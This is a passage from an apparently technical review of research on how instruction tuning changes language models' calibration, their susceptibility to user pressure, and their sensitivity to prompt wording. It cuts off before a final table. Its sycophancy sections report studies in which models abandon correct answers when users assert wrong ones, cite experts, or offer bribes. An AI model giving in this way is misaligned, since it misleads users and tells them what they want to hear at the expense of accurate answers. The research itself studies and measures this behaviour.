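Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure confidence. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including those that affect only its wording. Supervised tuning makes the wording more consistent and so more predictable, which could raise this average even if the model's confidence in the fact hasn't increased. Nakkiran and colleagues group answers by meaning, which removes the effect of wording. Wording can't explain the result for Dolly, though, because its answers were choices among fixed options.

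The training data probably matter more. Cross-entropy training makes a model's probabilities match its training data, and demonstrations written for a chatbot are not a fair sample of trivia questions or medical abstracts. The demonstrations also tend to give one answer without expressing doubt. Nakkiran and colleagues restrict their prediction to questions that resemble the training data, and note that image classifiers often become miscalibrated when developers keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise. Supervised tuning on a small set of demonstrations could cause miscalibration in the same way.

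An experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao supports this reading. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data from seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
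| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised tuning removed most of the error. But the researchers trained on the same seven tasks they tested, and the data included examples of judging whether an answer was correct. So supervised tuning can produce good calibration when its examples resemble the test, but ordinary instruction data may not resemble it. Reinforcement learning and DPO also lowered the error somewhat, mainly by raising accuracy. Since the starting model was already overconfident, the experiment can't show how much those methods would harm a well-calibrated one.

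The best training method also depends on how the confidence is used. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on mathematics, again with several methods. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it started reasoning was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32. Its confidence over complete solutions was much better. When the researchers let only the most confident tenth of the solutions vote on the answer, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the supervised model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

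The evidence therefore suggests that instruction tuning can harm calibration but doesn't always do so. Released instruct models are usually less well calibrated than their bases when researchers measure answer probabilities or agreement. There is a clear reason for preference training to cause this, and it did in the Mistral lineage. Supervised tuning caused some of the loss of calibration in OLMo 2 and all of it in Dolly, but repaired it in Qwen3.

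### Rescaling the probabilities

The cheapest repair is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Researchers choose the value that works best on questions with known answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), the best temperature for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions was 3.3, which lowers a confidence of 96% to 72%.

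Rescaling every logit by the same positive factor doesn't change which answer the model ranks highest, whether or not the input is perturbed. A developer can therefore correct overconfidence this way without making answers easier to flip.

Tan and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a calibration method that needs no labeled answers. They gave the instruct model's answer to its base model and used the base model's probabilities as the measure of confidence. The table shows the calibration error on TriviaQA in percentage points.

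| Instruct model | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 21.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Both methods work well here, but each has a weakness. A temperature chosen on one set of questions may not suit another. For Llama, using a temperature from a different set raised the error by an average of 8.9 points compared with using one from the same set. The base model's probabilities were a poor guide on harder questions. On Natural Questions, they cut Llama's error only from 45.3 points to 24.6, while a temperature fitted to that set cut it to 4.6. Using these probabilities also requires access to the base model's weights.

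Tan and colleagues also trained a single linear map from the instruct model's final hidden states to the base model's. Passing the mapped states through the base model's output layer gave a calibration error of 3.9 points for Llama on TriviaQA, nearly as low as the full base model's. The instruct model's final hidden states must therefore still contain much of the information that determines the base model's confidence, even though the instruct model's output probabilities don't reflect it.

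Rescaling logits doesn't help with stated confidence or with answers in the user's own chat window, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a simple change that does. Instruct models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user, by 18 points on average when they state a percentage. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for the percentage lowered the calibration error by about the same amount.

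### Changing the training

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during tuning. Label smoothing lowers the demonstrated token's target probability from the usual 1 to a slightly smaller value and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this can preserve calibration through supervised tuning. The method works much less well in some settings, and they link this to the size of a model's hidden states and vocabulary.

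*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calibration reward for reinforcement learning. A standard correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, so a model is not penalized for repeating the same wrong answer, which then looks as certain as a right one. The proposed method samples eight answers to each question and gives extra reward to right answers for agreeing with the others and to wrong answers for disagreeing. The researchers trained three instruct models and averaged the results over four sets of questions. Each cell gives the calibration error in percentage points, then the AUROC.

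| Further training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.3 / 0.75 | 25.9 / 0.79 | 20.1 / 0.74 |
| correctness reward | 18.6 / 0.77 | 25.8 / 0.78 | 20.6 / 0.75 |
| correctness and stated-confidence reward | 16.3 / 0.70 | 19.9 / 0.70 | 18.4 / 0.68 |
| correctness and agreement reward | 10.8 / 0.83 | 11.1 / 0.87 | 13.0 / 0.80 |

The third row uses the model's stated confidence and the others use agreement across samples, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Rewarding accurate stated percentages lowered the error but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding agreement improved both measures. The correctness reward alone hardly changed the average error, so this kind of reinforcement learning did little further harm to models that were already tuned.

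Adding the agreement reward lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, from 30.8% with the correctness reward alone to 27.0%. Without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model that is usually wrong can earn the agreement reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

### When overconfidence does harm

Overconfidence matters when a person or a program acts on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to legal and medical questions, where a false citation or a wrong dose is more dangerous if it comes without a sign of doubt. Someone reading a chatbot's reply doesn't see the token probabilities, so a 21-point error in them does no direct harm. But a stated percentage or a confident tone can mislead that reader, and adjusting the temperature on the logits of a multiple-choice test won't correct either.

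The added confidence does affect software that uses the probabilities. Suppose a clinic's program accepts answers above 80% confidence and sends the rest to a doctor. It accepts 60 answers from the first model in the worked example, 6 of them wrong, and all 100 from the second, 20 of them wrong. Either rescaling the second model's probabilities or raising the threshold to 90% fixes this, because that model still assigns higher probabilities to the answers that are more often right.

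Rescaling a model's confidence can't fix a poor ranking. In an extreme case from *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for a model's stated confidence on medical exam questions was about 48. This squeezed values between 50% and 100% into a range of roughly 50% to 62% but left their order unchanged, so the model was no better at deciding which questions to decline. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), higher temperatures reduced Gemma-31B's calibration error but could not correct the cases where it preferred the wrong answer.

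Extreme confidence can also make a confidence threshold hard to use. Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer is low. With the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After their supervised tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so the operator could control how often the system searched. At a threshold of 0.7, the system searched on 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

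Developers rarely publish calibration results, which users would need to judge whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards from nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, which showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse.

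## When a user insists on a wrong answer

If tuning makes a model more confident, it should be harder for a user to sway the model toward a wrong answer. De Marez and colleagues tested this on 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, using questions each model already answered correctly. On matched items, pressure flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the instruct models'. The gain seems to come from larger margins, because relative to their own margin scale, the instruct models were about as easy to push as the base models. The gain also depends on model size, and some small models became much easier to mislead after tuning.

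### Thirteen kinds of pressure

The questions come from PlausibleQA, a dataset that pairs each question with several believable wrong answers. The researchers offered the right answer and one wrong answer as the only two options, in both orders to cancel any preference for one option letter. They kept an item only if the model favored the right answer without pressure and also gave it in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. The median number of correct attempts was 19, well above this minimum.

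They then added one of 13 kinds of social pressure to the prompt, eight of which endorse the wrong answer. Across all the models, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a random person's 46% and a majority's only 21%. When users themselves endorsed the wrong answer, the rate rose with their stated certainty, from 17% when very unsure to 47% when very sure. Offering a bribe for the wrong answer flipped 33%.

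The other five kinds are controls, such as a user who claims to be a professor but suggests no answer. They flipped fewer than 1% of answers, and De Marez and colleagues conclude that the endorsement causes the flips. But none of the controls names the wrong answer, so they can't separate the effect of endorsing it from the effect of mentioning it. Yao and colleagues included a sentence that only mentions an option, "One of the listed options is B". It moved models toward B at least half as far as a professor's statement did, and a third to three quarters as far as a user's insistence. Some of the apparent deference is therefore just the effect of seeing an option named.

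The ranking of pressures may differ for other kinds of model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. In a single turn, plain statements had the strongest effect, with an average sycophancy rate of 57.9%, compared with 45.1% for appeals to authority.

### Margin and sensitivity

An answer flips when the push toward the wrong option, $-\Delta S$, exceeds the starting margin, $S_0$. De Marez and colleagues call the two parts of robustness "truth margin" and "manipulation sensitivity".

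Suppose a base model favors the right answer by 1.5, and a user's remark takes away 2. The margin falls to −0.5 and the answer flips. The instruct model favors the same answer by 9, and the remark takes away 6, so it keeps its answer with a margin of 3. The instruct model ends up 3.5 ahead of the base model, which splits into the two parts like this:

$$3 - (-0.5) = \underbrace{(9 - 1.5)}_{\text{margin}} + \underbrace{(-6 - (-2))}_{\text{sensitivity}} = 7.5 - 4.$$

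Measured in logits, the instruct model is three times as sensitive to the remark as the base model, with a shift of 6 against 2. It could still be less sensitive relative to how much its margins vary between questions. If the standard deviation of those margins is 8 in the instruct model and 2 in the base model, the remark moved the instruct model by 0.75 standard deviations and the base model by 1.

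The real models gave the following median differences between instruct and base. A positive number favors the instruct model.

| Part | In logits | In standard deviations of each model's own margins |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +10.75 | +1.10 |
| Sensitivity | −2.67 | +0.15 |

The scaled difference in sensitivity is too small to detect. Its 95% interval runs from −0.19 to +0.49 when the analysis allows for variation between models, so a moderate improvement or a slight worsening remains possible.

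The raw gain of 10.75 logits overstates how much instruction tuning protects a model's answers, although De Marez and colleagues regard it as the relevant measure because flips happen in logits. The instruct models' margins varied 3.9 times as much as the base models', so part of the gain is only a change of scale, which gives no protection. The scaled gain of 1.10 is better evidence because uniformly scaling the logits would leave it at zero. Flip rates were also 3.7 to 9.6 percentage points lower in the instruct models, whether the two versions preferred an answer weakly or strongly, which shows that tuning did more than scale the logits.

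Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in five model lineages with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the prompt included "I think the answer is B", post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, even though the sentence pushed them at least as hard. Within each model, the push varied across answers by at most a factor of two or three, while the margins varied several-fold. Whether an answer flipped therefore depended mostly on its margin.

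In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the one the cue favored. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times and the instruct version about 5,950 times. The instruct versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo-2 also switched far more often than their base versions. Only Qwen2.5's base model switched more often than its instruct version.

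Raw counts can mislead because a model that can answer fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to lose. But Gupta and colleagues also report rates among only the questions the model could answer correctly, and in OLMo-2 these rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised tuning. The kind of cue may matter more. Only one of their seven cues is a user's stated belief, while others include worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply from the model. An instruct model is trained to treat the conversation so far as its own, so it may follow a fake reply that has no effect on a base model. The two studies share four model families, so running the same prompts through both procedures could settle the disagreement.

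### Small models and large ones

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and instruct models, measuring each model's flip rate under the pressure that worked best against it. By this worst-case measure, the instruct version was more robust in 17 pairs. The six exceptions were Qwen3-14B and five small models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the flip rate by a median of 42 percentage points where it did harm, but lowered it by a median of only 9 where it helped.

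Both parts of robustness, margin and sensitivity, contribute to this reversal. In the smallest models, tuning added little margin. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, it also increased sensitivity by a median of 0.91 standard deviations. In larger models, tuning added more margin and slightly reduced sensitivity. To test whether these changes were enough to explain the reversal, the researchers simulated flip rates after removing the average differences in margin and sensitivity between base and instruct models. This reduced the share of variation attributable to the interaction between size and tuning by about 80%.

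Statistical tests show a clear benefit from tuning above 7 billion parameters and no reliable effect below. But 7 billion is the middle of the sizes tested, and nothing suggests that models change abruptly there. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 were the only families in which the effect of tuning switched just once, from harm to benefit, as model size increased. In the other four families, it went back and forth.

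Size also explains why the overall drop in flips, from 23.3% to 16.3%, is reliable in one respect but not in another. The comparison uses 28,704 paired observations, but these come from only 87 questions and 23 model pairs. De Marez and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. When they redrew the questions and kept the models fixed, the drop was between 5.2 and 8.9 percentage points in 95% of the samples. The same 23 pairs would therefore probably show a similar average benefit on other questions of this kind.

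Resampling the model pairs tests whether the overall benefit would extend to other models. Suppose there were just three pairs, and tuning changed their flip rates by −12, −10 and +15 points. The average is a drop of about 2 points, and it would stay near that on new questions if each pair behaved as before. But a new sample of pairs might include the last one twice and the first one once, which would make the average a rise of 6 points. The real data have the same problem because the sign of the effect changes with model size, and the overall benefit failed this test. A developer with a 1-billion-parameter model therefore can't rely on the average.

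The comparison also can't show which training stage hurts the small models, because it uses each vendor's finished model. Vendors may well train their small models differently from their large ones, for instance by having them imitate a larger model, so the apparent effect of size could come from a difference in training.

### Beliefs, authority and bribes

Tuning protected the models better against some kinds of pressure than others. The table groups the eight endorsements into three families, with 95% intervals computed by resampling the questions.

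| Pressure | Change in flip rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| User's stated belief | −9.1 | −11.2 to −7.2 |
| Authority | −6.3 | −8.4 to −4.2 |
| Bribery | −0.7 | −3.4 to +1.9 |

Only the result for stated belief also held up when the researchers redrew the model pairs.

Under bribery, instruction tuning produced a large median gain in margin but almost no change in behavior. The margin gain is the same for all three families because the researchers measured it before applying any pressure. Even after the bribe, the typical instruct model was 7.19 logits further on the side of the truth than its base. But most of the extra margin was on answers that were never going to flip. Among the answers near the boundary, the instruct models kept 327 that the base models had given up and gave up 301 that the base models had kept, a net improvement of 26 in 3,588.

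Tuning barely helped when users offered bribes but helped more than it did overall when they stated a belief, so a test using only one of these would have misjudged its overall effect. Pandere and colleagues found that instruct models reject a bare false sentence more often than their base models do. This fits the belief result best, since both involve a short claim with no support.

### After the model has answered

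De Marez and colleagues applied the pressure before the model answered and read the answer directly after the word "Answer:", so the model could not hedge, explain itself or choose a third option. In a real disagreement, the user usually objects to something the model has already said, and the larger margins protect much less in that case.

Yao and colleagues tested both situations with the same sentence, "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. The post-trained models changed between 12% and 52% of their correct answers when the sentence came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. When it came before the question, the models rarely changed the fifth of their answers with the largest margins. When it came as a reply, OLMo-2 changed all of these at every training stage, and the instruct versions of Llama and Mistral changed nearly all.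 Qwen2.5's instruct version changed only about a quarter, fewer than its base version. Yao and colleagues call the behavior of OLMo-2, Llama and Mistral compliance, because a model that was using the user's claim as evidence would change answers with large margins less readily than those with small ones.

When the user only expressed doubt, the base models mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models kept theirs less often at every level of certainty. They backed down less often when they were more certain, but even on their most certain answers they backed down in 6% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* describes a related pattern in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which tended to stick to their own answers but were also too strongly influenced by advice that contradicted them.

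Results from debates are similar. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) told models to defend a position and then had a user disagree without giving reasons. They measured how often models that began on the assigned side were still on that side after one objection.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 15% |
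| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98% |
| Llama, 70B | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 100% |

The serious losses are again in the smaller models, though De Marez and colleagues mostly found a benefit at those sizes. Base models tended to repeat the same text from one turn to the next, which gave them an advantage here that has little to do with conviction.

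Larger models don't always hold their position better in conversation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used 11 challenges on 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly, and Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. In Hong and colleagues' debates, by contrast, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct held its position for 4.90 turns on average and the 7B version for 0.83. The results may differ because Hong and colleagues told the models to keep their position, and a larger model may be better at following that instruction.

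The same work on preference data shows that how often a model gives in to a user's wrong answer depends heavily on the training recipe. OLMo-3-7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised tuning and 32% after DPO. Part of the preference data paired responses from Qwen3-32B, labeled good, with responses from Qwen3-0.6B, labeled bad. Training on that part alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Hardly any of the examples involved a user correcting the model, so a developer reading the data would have had little warning of this effect.

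Current models still give in, though outsiders can't compare the closed ones with their base models. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of cases with an ordinary system prompt. A prompt that told it to hold its position under pressure but stay warm toward the user reduced this to 8.2%.

### If developers correct the overconfidence

Instruct models' larger margins protect right answers from a misleading prompt, but the models are often overconfident. De Marez and colleagues warn that reducing this overconfidence could also remove the protection. Neither accuracy nor calibration error would reveal the loss. They did not test this and present it as an open question.

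The risk depends on whether the method shrinks the push along with the margin. The instruct model in the worked example has a margin of 9 and a push of 6. Dividing its logits by 4, as temperature scaling would, reduces the margin to 2.25 and the push to 1.5, so the model keeps its answer. If further training instead lowered the margin to 2.25 and left the push at 6, the user's remark would flip the answer, even though the model would still answer correctly when nobody objected and its confidence might match its accuracy better.

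One of the two training methods that the warning cites is described by Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*. It adds a calibration term to DPO. If $c$ is the model's confidence in its predicted token and $z$ an estimate of the chance that the token is right, the term is

$$z(1-c) + (1-z)c = z + (1-2z)\,c.$$

The estimate $z$ is above one half when the correct token leads its strongest rival and below one half when it trails. With $z$ held fixed, the term rewards higher confidence in right tokens and lower confidence in wrong ones. It does not directly tend to shrink the margins that De Marez and colleagues measured, which all belong to right answers. Parikh and colleagues report lower calibration error than with DPO alone and largely unchanged accuracy, but those results don't measure how much a user's remark would shift the model's output. The training could still change the model's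 sensitivity to such remarks.

The closest experimental evidence is mildly reassuring. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports better calibration across a conversation and more resistance to persuasion. However, the resistance comes from a procedure that chooses the reply by comparing the model's confidence in several candidates as it writes. The procedure doesn't reduce the margins, so the result doesn't test the warning. Asking a model to state its confidence may even backfire. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that this made models easier to persuade.

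Some loss of margin would be welcome, because a large margin also makes wrong answers harder to change. De Marez and colleagues could not measure this drawback because they kept only items that the models got right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured a similar drawback by training instruct models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers by 32.9 points. It also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers when given evidence, by about 50 points.

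The two goals don't always conflict. On questions about people, places and works, the same kind of training improved both. When Ma and colleagues added examples of justified corrections to the fact-checking data, Llama gave up right answers 26.4 points less often than before training and became slightly better at using evidence. The combined training worked less well on other models, and Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure well before training, gave in more often on three of the four datasets.

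## Rewording the request and altering the problem

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answers, or their quality, change between requests that mean the same thing, such as "choose the correct answer" and "pick the right option." Neither wording restricts the form of the answer, as a ban on commas would. Switching between them gives a model no reason to change its answer, whereas a user who insists on a wrong answer gives it at least some. Studies that compare answers or accuracy mostly find tuned models about as stable as the models they were tuned from, or more stable. Two studies that measured probabilities or the variety of sampled answers found tuned models more sensitive, but both measures also change with a model's confidence.

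### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023), an early large test of rewording, collected 319 instructions for benchmark tasks, written by 36 graduate students. It compared each tuned model only with itself, measuring accuracy on these unfamiliar instructions and on familiar ones from the model's own tuning data. The table gives average accuracy in percent over MMLU and three groups of tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests.

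| Model | Familiar instructions | Unfamiliar instructions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average loss was 3.8 points, but it varied a lot between tasks. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, while Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks that required sorting items into several classes. This may be because the students' instructions for MMLU produced hidden states close to those from familiar instructions, while their instructions for BIG-bench produced states further away.

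Over seven tasks, Flan-T5-11B did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. For example, a prompt might ask it to identify the language of a sentence but open with an instruction to name the category that four words belong to. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar instructions was no smaller in larger Flan-T5 models, at sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* reports that adding solved examples to the prompt helped slightly, but the benefit depended on which examples the researchers chose.

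In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change, adding phrases such as "without generating unrelated text" to instructions that models had seen in tuning. With ten synonyms for "unrelated", the average MMLU accuracy of FLAN-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, fell from 53.1% to 48.8%. When they also replaced "text" with "questions", it fell to 18%. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the model must often have failed to answer in the form that the exact-match scoring required, which explains at least part of the loss. The smallest model they tested lost little more than a point on MMLU.

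Neither study tested the models before tuning. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, did, using the original LLaMA-7B and ten models tuned from it on different instruction datasets. They used three measures:

- On MMLU, they took the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy over three instructions. It was 1.6 points for LLaMA and between 0.2 and 1.1 for the tuned models.
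- On sentences to complete, such as "X was born in" and "X is originally from", they measured how often paraphrases led to the same prediction. LLaMA scored 81.9% and the tuned models 80.5% to 84.8%. Six of the ten improved by more than the variation between prompt formats.
- On three kinds of classification task, after further training on each task, all ten tuned models were more consistent under paraphrase than LLaMA, though one by only 0.1 points.

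The improvement in factual consistency may come from better recall. In all ten tuned models, the hidden states at the subject's name encoded more words related to it. But this was also true of the models whose consistency did not improve, so better recall can't be the whole explanation. Fierro and colleagues also gave LLaMA different prompts from the tuned models, to suit its training, which weakens the comparison.

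The results of Sun and colleagues and of Fierro and colleagues are compatible, because a tuned model can do best on the wordings it was trained on and still handle new ones better than its base model does. Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers made from LLaMA-7B, scored 41.9% on MMLU with familiar instructions and 39.7% with unfamiliar ones. LLaMA itself scored 31.1% in the test by Fierro and colleagues. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but Alpaca seems to have lost only a small part of its gain from tuning when the instructions were unfamiliar.

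### Sensitivity measured by probability

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested the effect of instruction tuning alone on five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three instruction datasets. They measured sensitivity to wording with an index called POSIX, which records how much the log-probability of a model's response to one wording of a request changes when the request is reworded. They varied 5,000 prompts with spelling errors, rephrasings and changes of format.

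With the usual training loss, the tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models, and for Llama-3-8B this happened with all three datasets. Preference training can't be responsible, so this is some of the best evidence for the strong hypothesis. Chatterjee and colleagues also report that the usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence, because they compared the usual loss with 34 variants, and a loss picked at random would on average come first less than once in 15 tries.

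Like raw logits, the index can change when only the model's confidence changes. Suppose a base model has two possible answers and gives "Paris" 60% under one wording and 52% under another. The log-probability differs by 0.14. If tuning multiplied every logit by four, the probabilities would become 84% and 58%, and the difference would rise to 0.37. The model would still answer "Paris" both times. For answers that are already almost certain, greater confidence lowers the index instead. To find out whether the tuned models became less stable, the researchers would also have to count how often rewording changed the answer.

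Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They took 12 answers to each question, divided equally among several paraphrases, and represented each answer as a vector. The total variance of these vectors, $U_t$, is the sum of two parts. One is the average variance among answers to the same paraphrase, $U_a$, and the other is the variance between the paraphrases' average answers, $U_e$. The prompt sensitivity ratio is the second part's share of the total,

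$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small constant that avoids division by zero. Even if wording had no effect, random differences between small samples would produce some variance between paraphrases. Cox and colleagues therefore compare the ratio with a baseline of one divided by the number of answers per paraphrase.

| Paraphrases × answers | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Baseline |
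|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 50.0% |

The chat model has the higher ratio in all eight comparisons, and Cox and colleagues conclude that it is more sensitive to wording. But the ratio can rise without an increase in sensitivity. Suppose a base model has a variance of 1 between paraphrases and 3 within them, so the ratio is 25%. If tuning halved only the variance within paraphrases, the ratio would rise to 40%, even though rewording had the same effect as before.

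The small constant also inflates the scores of stable models. If a model gives the same answer all 12 times, both variances are zero and the ratio is $\epsilon/2\epsilon$, or 50%. A perfectly stable model would therefore score far above the baseline of 16.7% in the first row. The chat model may well repeat answers more often, since preference training tends to make models more certain, and this alone would raise its average. In the last row the baseline is also 50%, so repeated answers no longer count as sensitivity, and the gap between the two models is only about one point. If the chat model really differed in sensitivity, the gap should have shrunk less.

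The study's other result is more convincing. Cox and colleagues tested how well the variance of the 12 answers separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the chat model's AUROC rose from 0.79 with one paraphrase to 0.84 with six, while the base model's stayed at about 0.88. Asking the chat model the same question in several ways revealed uncertainty that repeating one wording did not. This helps anyone who needs to know when to trust the chat model's answers, whether or not it is more sensitive than its base.

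### One training instruction and ten test instructions

Developers often tune a model further for a single task, using one fixed instruction. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) studied how this affects search, where a model judges whether a passage is relevant to a query. Choi started with instruct models, so the results concern additional tuning rather than the step from base to instruct.

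Choi trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages. One training instruction only asked whether the passage answers the query. Another added a detailed definition of relevance, which excluded passages that merely touch on the topic. Choi then tested each model with ten other instructions for the same task. The models ranked passages by the log-probability of "Relevant" minus that of "Irrelevant", and a standard score from 0 to 1, nDCG@10, measured the quality of the top ten results. If $M_k$ is the score with instruction $k$ and $\bar{M}$ the average, then sensitivity is the standard deviation over the ten instructions:

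$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(M_k - \bar{M}\right)^2}.$$

| Model | Training instruction | Mean quality, before → after | Sensitivity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | short | 0.3745 → 0.5244 | 0.0905 → 0.0265 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | detailed | 0.3745 → 0.5015 | 0.0905 → 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | short | 0.6383 → 0.7240 | 0.0332 → 0.0143 |
| Qwen3-4B | detailed | 0.6383 → 0.7096 | 0.0332 → 0.0152 |
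| Qwen3-8B | short | 0.7096 → 0.7405 | 0.0126 → 0.0086 |
| Qwen3-8B | detailed | 0.7096 → 0.7293 | 0.0126 → 0.0189 |

In the two smaller models, sensitivity fell by 54% to 71%, which is unlikely to be chance. In the 8B model, the short instruction raised quality and lowered sensitivity, while the detailed one raised both. The detailed instruction's result looks like the pattern the strong hypothesis describes, but neither change in sensitivity is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference in sensitivity between the two instructions is more reliable. It was 0.0103 (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173) and had the same sign in all three training runs. A third instruction, also longer than the short one, gave almost the same difference.

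After training with the detailed instruction, the 8B model improved on eight of the ten test instructions and got worse on two. The largest drop, from 0.7019 to 0.6900, came with the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?" Its lowest score across the ten instructions barely changed, from 0.6887 before training to 0.6900 after. The model became more sensitive to wording because it improved much more with some instructions than with others. After training with the short instruction, it improved with all ten.

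The effect of the training instruction did not clearly extend to other models. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction as Qwen3-8B, but it could be chance, and Mistral-7B showed no such difference. The result also depended on how Choi read the model's answer. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its label on a product-search task, its sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so invalid output can't explain why the two methods disagree.

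*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Choi, 2026) associates both larger size and supervised tuning with lower prompt sensitivity across open models. Choi's results for the smaller Qwen models agree with this, and the 8B results suggest there is less to gain once a model is stable.

### A 33-point deficit in arithmetic

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss than any of these. The researchers gave eight pairs of base and instruct models the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with either eight solved examples in the prompt or none (zero-shot). They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts gave the right answer. The table shows the percentage solved.

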